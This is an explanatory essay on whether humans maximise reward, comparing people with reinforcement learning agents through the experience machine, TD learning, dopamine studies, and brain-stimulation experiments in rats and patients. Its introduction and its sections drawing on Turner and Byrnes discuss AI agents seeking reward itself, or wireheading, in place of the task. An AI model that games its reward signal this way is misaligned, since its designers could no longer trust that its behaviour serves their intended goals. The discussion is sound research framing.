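# Do People Maximise Reward? The Experience Machine, Self-Sacrifice and the Comparison with Reinforcement Learning Agents

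## What it would mean for people to maximise reward

In neuroscience and computer science, reward is a signal that makes whatever behaviour led to it more likely to happen again. Brains learn partly in this way. So do reinforcement learning (RL) agents, which are computer programs adjusted during training to collect more of a number their designers call reward. This similarity has revived a claim much older than either science, that people do everything for the sake of reward. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher, wrote in 1780 that pain and pleasure are mankind's two sovereign masters. Some AI researchers similarly expect capable RL agents to end up seeking reward itself. People seem relevant to that expectation because they learn from reward, yet many say they would turn down reward that came without the things that normally bring it.

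Suppose a mother's son is missing after an earthquake, and she can choose one of two outcomes. In the first, he dies, but she feels certain for the rest of her life that he is safe. In the second, he lives, but she always believes that he died. Parents rarely face this choice outside thought experiments, because they usually feel relief when their child is in fact safe. Most would presumably say that they would choose for the child to live. Whether a mother who does so has turned down reward depends on what "reward" means, and people use the word for at least five things.

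### Five things called reward

In RL the word has an exact meaning. The *agent* is whatever does the choosing, for instance a program that plays chess or steers a robot. At each time step it observes its situation, acts, and receives a single number, the reward. Its *policy* is the rule by which it picks actions in each situation, and this can be anything from a small table to a large neural network. What training is meant to increase is the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones usually counting for less:

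Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + … = Σ γᵏrₜ₊ₖ₊₁, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Here rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at time t, and γ (gamma), the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that an agent can take a short path that gives a reward of 4 at once and nothing afterwards, or a long path that gives rewards of 0, then 2, then 5. With γ = 0.9 the short path has a return of 4 and the long path a return of 0 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.85, so the long path is better. With γ = 0.5 the long path's return falls to 0 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 5 = 2.25, so the short path is better. Maximising reward in this setting means following the policy with the highest expected return.

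In most RL methods, the agent also keeps estimates of the return it can expect from each situation, called its *learned values*. One step along the long path, the agent has received no reward, but with γ = 0.9 its situation is worth 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5, and an agent that has learned this will go there. It chooses according to its learned values, which it formed from earlier rewards.

People don't receive a numerical reward after each action, so the claim that they maximise reward in the reinforcement learning sense can only mean that their behaviour maximises total expected reward under some assignment of rewards to situations and actions. If we can choose the assignment after seeing the behaviour, any behaviour satisfies the claim. For example, if we assign a person a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, she is a perfect maximiser. The claim has content only once someone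 has specified which quantity in a person is the reward.

In the brain, reward is the signal that strengthens whatever led to it. There is probably no single signal of this kind. Many systems in the brain register how good or bad a sensation or a state of the body is, and "the reward signal" is shorthand for their joint effect. The claim that people maximise reward then means that they act so as to get as much of that signal as they can, by whatever route. If it is true, we would expect the mother to take the relief, assuming that a lifetime of relief produces more of the signal than a lifetime of grief.

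Felt pleasure is a third candidate, and the most common one in everyday talk. The evidence is against simply equating it with the brain's reward signal as experienced from the inside. *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism* (Garson, 2016), a philosophical paper on an ambiguity in Bentham's claim, cites research suggesting that wanting a thing and liking it depend on different brain mechanisms. Wanting seems to involve a dopamine pathway, and liking various opioid and endocannabinoid receptors. Garson also mentions patients with Parkinson's disease who compulsively seek more of their medication, L-DOPA, although they do not greatly enjoy it. Such patients are poor at maximising pleasure, though they might be good at maximising something else in the brain.

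Reproductive success is sometimes described as evolution's reward, but individuals don't receive it as a signal, and people who were trying to maximise it would have little use for contraception. The AI researcher Alex Turner (2022) notes in *Reward is not the optimization target* that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that optimise for it. If reward means reproductive success, the mother's choice to take the rescue counts as maximising it, because she keeps alive a child who carries half her genes, even though she gives up pleasure and very likely a great deal of the brain's reward signal.

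The remaining sense of reward is getting whatever one wants. The mother maximises reward in this sense when she chooses the rescue over the relief, because she wants the rescue more. Had she chosen the relief, that would have shown that she wanted it more, and she would still have maximised reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) illustrates the problem with two soldiers, one who throws himself on a grenade to save the others and one who pushes a comrade onto it to save himself. If self-interest is the satisfaction of all one's preferences, the two men are equally selfish, since each does what he most wants. On this definition, people maximise reward whatever they do, so we learn nothing about their motives from the claim that they do.

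### What a reward optimiser would choose

Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. In his example, a reward optimiser would rather receive the reward that normally comes from eating pizza, without eating any, than eat the pizza and receive no reward. This definition turns the vague claim that people maximise reward into a question about their choices alone. An agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward or searching for ways to get more.

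To apply this to a person, we have to decide what counts as the reward and what counts as the task. For the mother, the task is her son's safety, and the reward can be either the relief she feels or the brain signal that goes with it. If she knowingly chooses the relief over his safety, and chooses in the same way about her friendships, work and health, she is a reward optimiser. A mother who believes a false message that her son is safe feels the same relief, but she has not chosen it over his safety.

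The word "reliably" is important because people may well be inconsistent. Turner suspects that most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry and needed the calories. He concludes that people usually have at least a weak motive to seek experiences for their own sake. He is talking about pleasure, and adds that he does not know how it relates to the brain's reward signals. If he is right, the same woman could choose like a reward optimiser at dinner but not when her son is missing. It then makes more sense to ask how strongly people care about reward, and in which parts of their lives, than to ask whether they are reward optimisers.

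### Trained by reward, or aiming at it

Turner uses the same pizza example to show how reward can shape a person who never thinks about it. Someone goes out with friends after work and takes a bite of pizza. The taste releases reward in the brain, and the brain then performs what RL researchers call credit assignment. It identifies the thoughts and decisions that led to the reward and makes them more likely in similar situations. Those thoughts might have been that it would be fun to see the friends, or that the pizza shop is nearby. They grow stronger even though none of them is about reward. If the diner had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought, and the diner would have become a little more like someone who aims at reward.

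So a person's history of training by reward doesn't settle what she wants, and her everyday behaviour may not either. On an ordinary evening, the person who wants pizza and the person who wants the reward go to the same shop, order the same thing and get the same reward. An observer who recorded a thousand such evenings could describe both as maximising reward and would predict both correctly. The description fails for the pizza-lover only when pizza and reward require different actions, as relief and rescue do for the mother. Turner also argues that most RL agents will not be reward optimisers, a claim he limited in 2023 to one family of training methods.

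Garson finds the same gap in Bentham's dictum. Garson's account rests on a standard distinction between two kinds of desire. A desire is *instrumental* if a person has it only because she believes that satisfying it will help satisfy another desire, as when someone wants a bus ticket to get home. Otherwise it is *ultimate*. Inferential hedonism, in Garson's terms, is the view that a person's only ultimate desires are for her own pleasure and freedom from pain. On this view, she wants a warm meal or a friend's recovery because she has inferred that it will make her feel better. Reinforcement hedonism is a view about what keeps ultimate desires in place, and it allows them to be about anything. A desire for another person's welfare can be ultimate, but it would soon disappear if it had no association with pleasure.

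On this second view, the mother can want her son's safety for its own sake, even though that desire would never have lasted without the pleasure he has given her. Garson counts the pleasure of imagining a desire fulfilled as well as the pleasure of fulfilling it, which lets him explain how a monk can have a lifelong, unsatisfied desire for sex. This also makes the view harder to refute, since it is pleasant to daydream about fulfilling almost any lasting desire.

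### Three doctrines about pleasure and self-interest

Philosophers usually mean inferential hedonism when they speak of *psychological hedonism*, the claim that people ultimately aim only at their own pleasure and the avoidance of their own pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* classes it as an empirical thesis about what motivates people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most versions also cover unconscious desires, so the mother's sincere report that she was thinking only of her son would not refute them.

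*Psychological egoism* is the broader claim that each person ultimately aims only at her own good, which may include things other than pleasure, such as power or knowledge. Egoists can accept that people help one another, provided that the help is a means to the helper's own good. They can also accept weakness of will, since someone who gives in to temptation may still be pursuing her own good, but badly. The two doctrines differ over a runner who would rather win a race and never find out than be wrongly certain that she had won. If she really has this preference, she is a counterexample to psychological hedonism, but egoists can count the victory as part of her own good.

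*Prudential hedonism* is the claim that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it. Because this is a claim about well-being rather than motives, a prudential hedonist can agree that the mother wants the rescue for her son's sake, and can admire her for choosing it, while insisting that it makes her own life worse. The view is easily confused with psychological hedonism because the same thought experiments are used against both. The best known is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that would give its user any experiences she liked. A person's refusal to plug in shows what she wants, but it bears on what would be good for her only if her wants are a guide to her good.

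### What evidence could separate the claims

The most direct test of the claim that people maximise the brain's reward signal is what they do when they can get the signal without its usual causes, from an electrode or a drug. If people who understand what these do mostly avoid them, that does not by itself refute the claim, because the return includes later rewards as well as the next one. Someone who avoids heroin because addiction would ruin the next twenty years may be maximising the signal over a lifetime. A refusal counts against the claim only when the person has good reason to expect more total signal from accepting.

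For felt pleasure, the relevant evidence is choices like the mother's. A psychological hedonist can reply that when she chooses, the thought of her son dying is unbearable, and she takes the option whose thought hurts less. This may be true, but it changes the doctrine. Originally she was supposed to be aiming at future pleasure, whereas now she is aiming at her son's survival and a present feeling pushes her towards it. Garson sets a high bar for decisively refuting inferential hedonism, which is to find a human being whose wanting is completely independent of anticipated pleasure. In 2016 he knew of no well-documented case in the neuroscientific literature. Patients on L-DOPA come close, but they may still expect some enjoyment. Outside the laboratory, the obvious candidate is the soldier who throws himself on a grenade, although nobody can ask him afterwards what he expected to feel. He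 is also a problem for egoists, who have to identify some benefit to himself that he could have been seeking.

Reinforcement hedonism can be tested in a different way. Garson concedes that his view would face a serious problem if a single brain process, such as a dopamine signal, both produced pleasure and strengthened desires, while the pleasure itself did none of the strengthening. Reward would still have trained people, but pleasure would only have accompanied the training.

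Another test is what happens to an unselfish desire once acting on it stops bringing pleasure. Suppose a man enjoys visiting an elderly neighbour until her illness makes the visits miserable. If he only ever wanted the enjoyment, his desire to visit should go as soon as he learns that the visits will be miserable, before he has made one. If he wants to keep her company for its own sake, and pleasure has merely kept that desire alive, learning this should change little, and the desire should fade gradually over many visits, if it fades at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that egoists could in principle support their case by showing that unselfish desires do not long survive the loss of their link to the person's own welfare, but reports that no such evidence has been forthcoming. Even if it were found, it would matter how quickly the desires faded. Reinforcement hedonism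 predicts a slow fade, and on that view the man's desire was unselfish for as long as it lasted.

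## How reward signals shape what the brain wants

If a desire fades gradually once acting on it stops bringing reward, the brain is presumably revising its estimate of how good the desired thing is a little at a time. Temporal-difference (TD) learning is an exact procedure for revising estimates in this way. The computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed it in the 1980s, drawing on data about how animals learn, and neuroscientists later used it to explain how reward trains the brain. It is still the standard account, although parts of it are now seriously disputed.

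### Learning from prediction errors

Let V(now) be an agent's learned value for its present situation. One step later the agent has received some reward, or none, and has arrived in a new situation with a learned value of its own. It can then work out how wrong the earlier estimate was. The difference is the *reward prediction error*, δ (delta):

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived and γ is the discount rate. A positive δ means that things have turned out better than expected. The agent corrects its old estimate by a fraction of the error, and α (alpha), the learning rate, sets the size of that fraction:

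V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

Suppose that a light comes on and a drop of juice follows, with a reward of 1. Nothing comes after the juice, so V(next) is 0 when it arrives. With α = 0.5 and γ = 1, the first four trials go like this:

| Trial | Learned value of the light | Error when the juice arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

Each error at the juice raises the light's value by half the error's size, which makes the next error at the juice smaller. Nothing predicts the light, so the expectation just before it comes on is about 0, and the light produces an error equal to its learned value. On the first trial all of the error occurs at the juice, and by the fourth nearly all of it occurs at the light. After the fourth trial the light's value is 0.9375. If the juice doesn't arrive on the next trial, the error is −0.9375 and the light's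 value drops by half.

The term V(next) lets value spread backwards. If a tone regularly comes before the light, the light's learned value makes the tone's error positive, so the tone gains value even though juice never directly follows it. In this way, an agent can come to value things many steps away from any reward.

### Dopamine and the error signal

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that certain neurons in the midbrain release across large parts of the brain. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, argued that many of these neurons signal an error like δ. Their evidence came from recordings of single neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and then got a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of practice,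 they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the firing fell below its resting rate when the juice was due, more than a second after the light, though nothing in between marked the time. The neurons also fired bursts at the juice again if it came half a second earlier or later than usual.

The results closely match the worked example, but not every neuron behaved this way. Schultz and colleagues reported that 55 to 80% of the neurons showed each response. The neurons also responded in much the same way to apple and juice, so their bursts carried little information about which one the monkey had received. An animal that learned from this signal alone might learn to approach food when it was thirsty, so other parts of the brain must track which kind of reward has arrived.

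In these recordings, dopamine corresponds to the error, δ, and not to the reward, r, although people often call it the brain's reward signal. Once a monkey is well trained, its dopamine neurons no longer burst when it receives the juice it is working for, because it now expects the juice. If we measured reward by the bursts, we would wrongly conclude that the juice had become worthless to the monkey. Information about r has to reach the dopamine neurons from somewhere else.

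Recordings show only that dopamine resembles an error signal, so researchers had to intervene to test whether it drives learning as an error signal would. They used an effect called blocking, in which a rat that already knows that a light predicts food learns nothing about a sound added to the light. On the TD account, the light already predicts the food completely, so there is no error to learn from. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes a 2013 experiment in which researchers stimulated rats' dopamine neurons in this situation, in effect supplying the missing error. The rats then learned about the added cue. In other experiments, briefly inhibiting the neurons had the effect of a negative error.

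### Later support and later trouble

In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) looked for the neural circuit that produces the prediction error. They exposed mice to an odour and then, instead of giving them food or water, used light to make dopamine fibres release dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. Over training, the dopamine neurons began to respond to the odour, and their firing dipped when the stimulation failed to come. Both effects were small, about 5% of the response to unexpected water. A group of cells in the accumbens also came to respond much as a learned value should, becoming more active after the odour but not reacting to the dopamine itself. When the researchers switched on cells of this kind in untrained mice, dopamine rose as the stimulation began and fell as it ended, roughly as the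 formula for δ requires.

Other results are harder to fit with ordinary TD learning. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught thirsty mice that a short tone came before sugar water. Mice with one minute between trials needed 94 trials on average to learn this, while mice with ten minutes between trials needed only 8.8, so both groups took about the same total time. In the ten-minute group, dopamine responses to the tone also appeared after about a tenth as many trials. Fewer rewards per day did not explain the difference, because mice given only six trials a day, one minute apart, learned as slowly as the other one-minute mice. In ordinary TD learning, the modeller sets α, and nothing makes it grow tenfold when rewards are ten times further apart.

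Burke and colleagues prefer a model in which the brain learns when a reward arrives, by working backwards to the cues that came before it. This model fitted their data better than the TD models they tried, including one whose learning rate they had scaled by hand. However, with an hour between trials, the proportional rule predicted that the mice would need 1.3 trials to learn, and they needed 3.6. The dispute matters more for how the brain calculates what to want than for what animals end up wanting. In both accounts, the tone means nothing to the mouse at first, but after enough pairings with sugar water it triggers both dopamine release and licking.

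The findings that Dudhabhate and Costa consider most damaging to the TD account suggest that dopamine helps animals learn which neutral events follow which, even when no reward is involved. If so, dopamine may signal errors in many kinds of prediction, and the amount of dopamine would be a poor measure of the amount of reward. They expect that the field will either substantially improve the TD account or give it up. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) raise a separate problem in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*. A burst of dopamine may affect what an animal does at that moment as well as what it learns for next time. This is one reason researchers separate wanting from liking.

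There is also some evidence from people. Davis, Perl and colleagues (2026), in *Single neurons in the human substantia nigra encode social learning signals*, recorded from neurosurgical patients playing an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Cells that were probably dopamine neurons tracked whether the other player's behaviour was better or worse than the norm the patient had come to expect, and did so more strongly when the opponent appeared as a human than as a computer. This is a preprint about a small region of the brain, but it suggests that error signals of this kind respond to social behaviour as well as to rewards like juice and sugar water.

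### Habits, plans and the devaluation test

TD learning on its own doesn't explain foresight. Campbell and colleagues estimated the discount rate in their mouse circuit at 0.53 per second, which would make food ten seconds away count for less than 0.2% as much as food now. Even at 0.9 per second, a figure they cite from another study, food a minute away would count for about as little. Yet mice will work for food further off than that, and people save for retirement.

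RL researchers distinguish two ways of choosing an action. A *model-free* agent stores a value for each situation or action and picks the option with the highest value. It may store a high value for pressing a lever without any record that the lever delivers food. A *model-based* agent predicts what each action will lead to, such as a food pellet dropping when it presses the lever, and chooses according to how good that outcome would be. Model-free choice is fast and takes little computation, and psychologists associate it with habit. Model-based choice is slower but adapts at once when circumstances change, and it is roughly what we mean by planning.

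The two agents normally press the same lever, so psychologists tell them apart with a *devaluation test*, which dates from experiments on rats in the early 1980s. First the rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter makes it feel sick after eating the pellets, until it refuses them. Finally the rat gets the lever back, but the experimenter withholds the pellets so that the rat can't learn the lever's new value by trying it. A planner should press less from the start, because it can combine its knowledge that the lever gives pellets with its new disgust for them. A creature of habit should go on pressing, because the value it has stored for the lever hasn't changed yet.

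Rats usually behave like planners after moderate training, but after very long training on the same lever they often act out of habit and keep pressing for food they would refuse to eat. Attempts to produce habits in people through long training have had mixed results. The two systems may also be less separate than their definitions suggest. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, devaluing a particular food immediately reduces the dopamine response to it, before the animal has had any new errors to learn from.

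The devaluation test has the same structure as the case of the man whose visits to an elderly neighbour become miserable. If he keeps going, he may want to keep her company for its own sake, but the rat experiments suggest that he may instead be going out of habit and no longer want anything from the visits. The two explanations predict different behaviour if the neighbour moves to a hospital across town. If he wants to keep her company, he will find out how to get there, but a habit of walking next door would not lead him to do that.

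### Why food stops being rewarding

A planner still needs to know how good the pellet is, and TD learning takes r as given. In an animal, something in the body has to set it. The neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed in 2014 that reward is the reduction of a bodily need. The body has a preferred level, or *setpoint*, for quantities such as energy, water and temperature. Its *drive* is a measure of how far it is from those levels, and the reward from an event is the drive before it minus the drive after it:

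r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose the setpoint for energy is 10, a snack adds 2, and drive is the square of the distance from the setpoint. For someone at 4, the snack reduces drive from 36 to 16, a reward of 20. At 8, the same snack reduces drive from 4 to 0, a reward of 4. At 10, it pushes the body past its setpoint and raises drive from 0 to 4, so the reward is −4. The snack has stopped being rewarding because the person is full, even though she may know exactly what it tastes like.

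The theory also explains why starving oneself in order to enjoy eating doesn't increase total reward. Going from 8 down to 4 loses 32 units of reward, and eating one's way back to 8 regains 32. Because the loss comes first and later rewards count for less, the result is a net loss of reward. Keramati and Gutkin proved more generally that, with a discount rate below 1, the behaviour that maximises return also minimises the discounted total of deviations from the setpoints. On this account, a person who maximised reward would appear to take sensible care of her body, and once she was at her setpoints she could gain no more reward. Researchers have since given artificial agents rewards of this type.

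In the model, reward at the moment of eating depends on an estimate, based on taste, of what the food will do for the body. This helps to explain why a sweetener without calories can be rewarding. It is less clear how far the theory extends beyond eating, drinking and keeping warm, since music, for example, has no obvious setpoint. The theory may extend more easily to company. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes work on mice in which researchers identified circuits in the hypothalamus that respond to isolation. This region regulates hunger and other bodily needs. Isolation is unpleasant for the mice, which makes them seek out other mice and interact more when reunited.

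### From a first taste to a plan

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has tried to explain learning, planning and innate needs together. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he describes the brain as running a form of model-based RL that nobody has yet invented. Its rewards are innate, and in effect pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. They come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he calls the steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out with almost no knowledge and learns over a lifetime. His main example is a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cream cake, that he ate once and has wanted again ever since.

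Before Byrnes took the first bite, his cortex had built a detailed model of the world by predicting what he would see, hear and feel next. This learning needs no reward, because what happens next shows whether a prediction was right. The model included cakes, forks and Byrnes himself, but nothing that made this cake especially attractive.

When he took the bite, some taste signals went to the cortex, where they added to his knowledge of cakes. Others went to the brainstem, where innate circuits responded to the taste, and to how hungry he was, by making him salivate, changing his heart rate and registering the event as good. Another set of circuits, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, had been predicting these reactions from whatever he was thinking. They had predicted something mildly pleasant, and the brainstem's stronger reaction corrected them, much as δ corrects V. This changed his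 gut expectation, even if he had already said and believed that the cake would be delicious. Afterwards, any thought of himself eating that cake came with a prediction of something good. Byrnes calls this overall rating of a thought its *valence*. People can't set their assessors' predictions at will, and Byrnes thinks this gives some protection against *wireheading*, or getting reward by acting on the signal instead of on what it was meant to track.

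In Byrnes's account, planning grows out of the same process. An idle thought about the cake has slightly positive valence. Thinking of a possible way to get a slice has more, deciding to order one has more still, and seeing the fork approach his mouth has the most. The assessors learned this ordering early in life from goals of every kind, because idle thoughts tend to come before plans, and plans before the thing itself. Value spreads backward through these thoughts as it did through lights and tones. Since thoughts with higher valence tend to persist and displace others, he drifts from daydreaming about the cake to dropping hints to his family before his birthday.

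One objection is that vividly imagining eating cake surely brings the idea of eating it to mind more strongly than planning a trip to a cash machine to get money for eggs and milk, even though the trip is more likely to lead to cake. Byrnes replies that something in the cortex must distinguish workable plans from fantasies, since people can tell them apart by introspection, and that the assessors learn to rate the plans higher. He leaves open what this is and admits that he has no rigorous model of this step.

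He also considers a person who feels sick today but has to order the cake for next week. The thought of ordering it is unpleasant because the steering subsystem responds to thoughts about eating according to the body's present state. She may order it anyway, either because the cake's valence is high enough to outweigh the nausea or because she thinks of herself as someone who plans ahead, and that thought has its own positive valence.

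The Asterisk essay treats this model, which comes from one theorist, as persuasive but "far from validated in its details". In its favour, the essay cites a 2023 study which found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one might expect if evolution had built many specific rewards there. Songbirds are also a helpful case, because their dopamine neurons respond to how closely a sung note matches the bird's memory of an older bird's song. Something learned can therefore help determine what is rewarding.

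Byrnes goes further and claims that every human desire, including the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from the steering subsystem. One of his arguments is that MuZero, a program that learns to play board games, would make random moves forever if its reward were always 0. This shows that an agent like MuZero needs some reward to want anything, which is a much weaker claim than his conclusion about people. He acknowledges that most evolutionary psychologists would reject his starting point, because they think evolution also built a lot of specific content into the cortex.

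### What acquires value

In all of these accounts, the learner attaches value to things it can recognise that regularly come before reward. Schultz and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated creature in an arena of coloured blocks. Blue blocks hold the most reward, green less and red the least. The creature learns only three numbers, one for each colour, and these are enough to steer it towards blue. Reward changes the numbers during training, but none of them stands for reward. A rat in a maze can learn in the same way that one junction is better than another, and it then has a reason to go there that concerns the place itself.

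People have far richer models of the world, so they can come to value far more things. On Byrnes's theory, a person can feel ashamed of making a mistake in front of a scientist she admires, even though the innate circuits behind shame contain no concept of a scientist. She has learned who the scientist is, and her assessors have learned to connect such people with the innate reaction. She can come to care about her friends, her street and her idea of herself as reliable through similar learning.

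None of this requires a concept of reward. Campbell and colleagues delivered dopamine directly to the fibres as the only reward, and the signal that resembled a learned value was still a response to an odour. People do have concepts of pleasure and reward, and these can gain value too, as in Turner's variation on the pizza example, where the diner is thinking about how rewarding the pizza will be.

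## Electrodes and drugs that deliver reward directly

If a light can gain value because juice follows it, a lever that sends current into the right part of the brain should gain value too. James Olds, a psychologist then at McGill University, first saw signs of this while using a hand-held button to give a rat brief shocks through an electrode in its brain. As the rat wandered around an open enclosure, it kept returning to the place where it had last been shocked, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999). *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) then showed that rats would press a lever repeatedly just for a short pulse of current. They pressed about as often as rats do for natural rewards, according to NeuWrite West's commentary *Olds & Milner, 1954*.

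This is literally wireheading, because the current delivers reward without food, safety or company. Drugs such as cocaine and heroin do something similar chemically, and far more people have taken them.

### What rats do for a pulse of current

In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) reported that rats stepped on an inactive pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because it was in their way when they looked out of the box, and at most five times an hour after that. When each press delivered up to half a second of current to a rewarding site, they pressed at least 200 times in the first hour. At the best sites, in the hypothalamus and midbrain, they pressed between 5,000 and 7,000 times an hour. Later researchers concentrated on the medial forebrain bundle, a large, mixed tract of nerve fibres that passes through this region.

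Olds made hungry rats run a maze for the current to test whether it merely set off a compulsive movement in a small box. They learned the maze almost as fast as hungry rats running for food. Their first run took over 100 seconds on average on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth, when they had received no current since the day before. They evidently remembered where it was and went to get it. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that gave their feet increasingly painful shocks. Well-fed rats put up with far more pain for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did for a meal.

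Pallikaras and Shizgal (2022), in *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, add that rats will run uphill and jump hurdles to reach the lever. They also recount an unpublished story about a monkey at an air force base that would not let go of the control until a mechanic rigged up a landing-gear motor to pull it away.

These results went against the leading theory of the time, that reward is always the reduction of a drive such as hunger. They could still be consistent with Keramati and Gutkin's later version of the theory, if the current produces the signal that normally accompanies the reduction of a need. The current would not reduce the need itself, which might explain why rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus showed no sign of having had enough. At some other sites, pressing varied with the rat's condition, as ordinary appetites do. Hungry rats pressed more than full ones,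 and one castrated rat pressed only when it was receiving testosterone.

However, rats limit how long they will work for stimulation and how strong a current they choose. In Shizgal's experiments, a rat earns each burst of stimulation by holding down a lever for a set time. As the required time grows, the rat spends more of the session resting, grooming and exploring. Stein and Ray (1959), in *Self-regulation of brain-stimulating current intensity in the rat*, gave two rats one lever that raised the current slightly with each press and another that lowered it. Both rats switched between the levers for hours and kept the current within a fairly narrow range. They may have avoided stronger currents because these spread further and can reach cells whose stimulation is unpleasant, rather than because they had enough reward.

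### Did rats press until they starved?

Olds's 1958 review reports that, in tests lasting 24 or 48 hours, rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed the lever for as long as they physically could. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward slowed down much sooner. One that pressed 1,000 times when it had the lever for an hour a day pressed only about 1,000 times in total when it had the lever all day. These results are less dramatic than popular accounts, which often report that Olds's rats pressed until they died of hunger.

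The longest test ran for 20 days. In *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, Valenstein and Beer (1964) let one rat press for stimulation whenever it liked. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute over the whole period, or about 840,000 in total. The researchers ended the test and saw no sign that the rat would have stopped. But a rat cannot live for 20 days without water, so it must have paused to drink, and very probably to eat.

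The starvation story has a basis in a 1965 experiment by Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy. They gave rats food only during a daily one-hour session, in which the rats could also press for stimulation. Of ten rats with electrodes aimed at the medial forebrain bundle, six largely ignored the food and lost weight, while four maintained their weight. All the rats with electrodes in the septal area, where Olds and Milner had first found the effect, also maintained their weight. Some rats therefore chose reward over the food that reward normally tracks, even when they needed the food, but the rat with 20 days of free access suggests that time pressure was an important part of the reason.

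### Robert Heath's patients

The best-known human cases come from Robert Heath, who founded the department of psychiatry and neurology at Tulane University in New Orleans. From 1950 he implanted electrodes in patients, most of them from the back wards of a state mental hospital. In Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, the journalist John Horgan describes a patient known as B-19, a 24-year-old gay man with epilepsy, depression and a history of drug use. Heath gave him a device with buttons that stimulated different parts of his brain. He pressed the button for the septal area 1,200 times in three hours, and 1,500 and 900 times on two other occasions. He reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal, and protested whenever the staff took the device away.

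*Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) also mentions euphoria, relaxation and confidence. BLTC's *Dr Robert Heath*, a page by a group that hopes to abolish suffering through biotechnology, quotes a description of the euphoria as almost overwhelming. But the patient's 1,200 presses in three hours average 400 an hour, less than a tenth of the rate Olds recorded at his best sites in rats.

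Heath wanted to make B-19 heterosexual. He paid a prostitute to have sex with B-19 while the electrodes were connected. He later claimed lasting success, but a more recent review of his work has questioned this. B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, so it is doubtful that he consented freely. The Independent's *The man who fried gay people’s brains* reports that Heath also tested a supposed brainwashing drug on a prisoner for the CIA, which he denied for decades, and that his department tested psychoactive drugs on prisoners under an army contract.

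The ethical problems also weaken the evidence. A man in custody had reasons to tell Heath what Heath hoped to hear, and Heath himself recorded what the man said. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein, who ran the 20-day rat experiment, accused Heath of working without proper controls and interpreting his data to fit what he wanted to find.

Heath's other patients give less support to the idea of a pleasure button. One man with narcolepsy, a disorder that causes sudden sleep, carried a stimulator for 17 weeks and pressed its septal button more than the others. HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, an extract from a book by the brain-stimulation researcher José Delgado, reports that this button made him feel good, as if he were building up to an orgasm, but that he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. The button also relieved his narcolepsy, which gave him another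 reason to press it.

Heath (1963), in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, concluded from two patients that people may stimulate a site at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One of them, a man with epilepsy, pressed one button more than the others even though it irritated him, because it made him feel he was about to recover a memory. Heath's group also worked with a patient who kept pressing up to 2,000 times after they had switched off the current. Although he had not eaten for seven hours, he ignored a tray of food until they told him to stop pressing, and then ate heartily. He later said he had known he could stop, and he may have kept pressing only because he thought they wanted him to.

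### A dial and a voltage setting

A later patient behaved more like the rats. Portenoy and colleagues (1986), in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, described a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had put an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She could adjust the strength of the stimulation herself, and discovered that it also produced erotic sensations. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She tampered with the device to get more current. At times she begged other people to limit her access to it, then demanded it back soon afterwards. The sensations did not lead to orgasm, and over time she suffered attacks of anxiety and long periods of almost complete inactivity.

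At least during the worst periods, she came as close as anyone on record to being a reward optimiser. But she asked others to take the device away, which someone who only wanted as much stimulation as possible would have no reason to do. The dial also probably didn't increase the total pleasure in her life.

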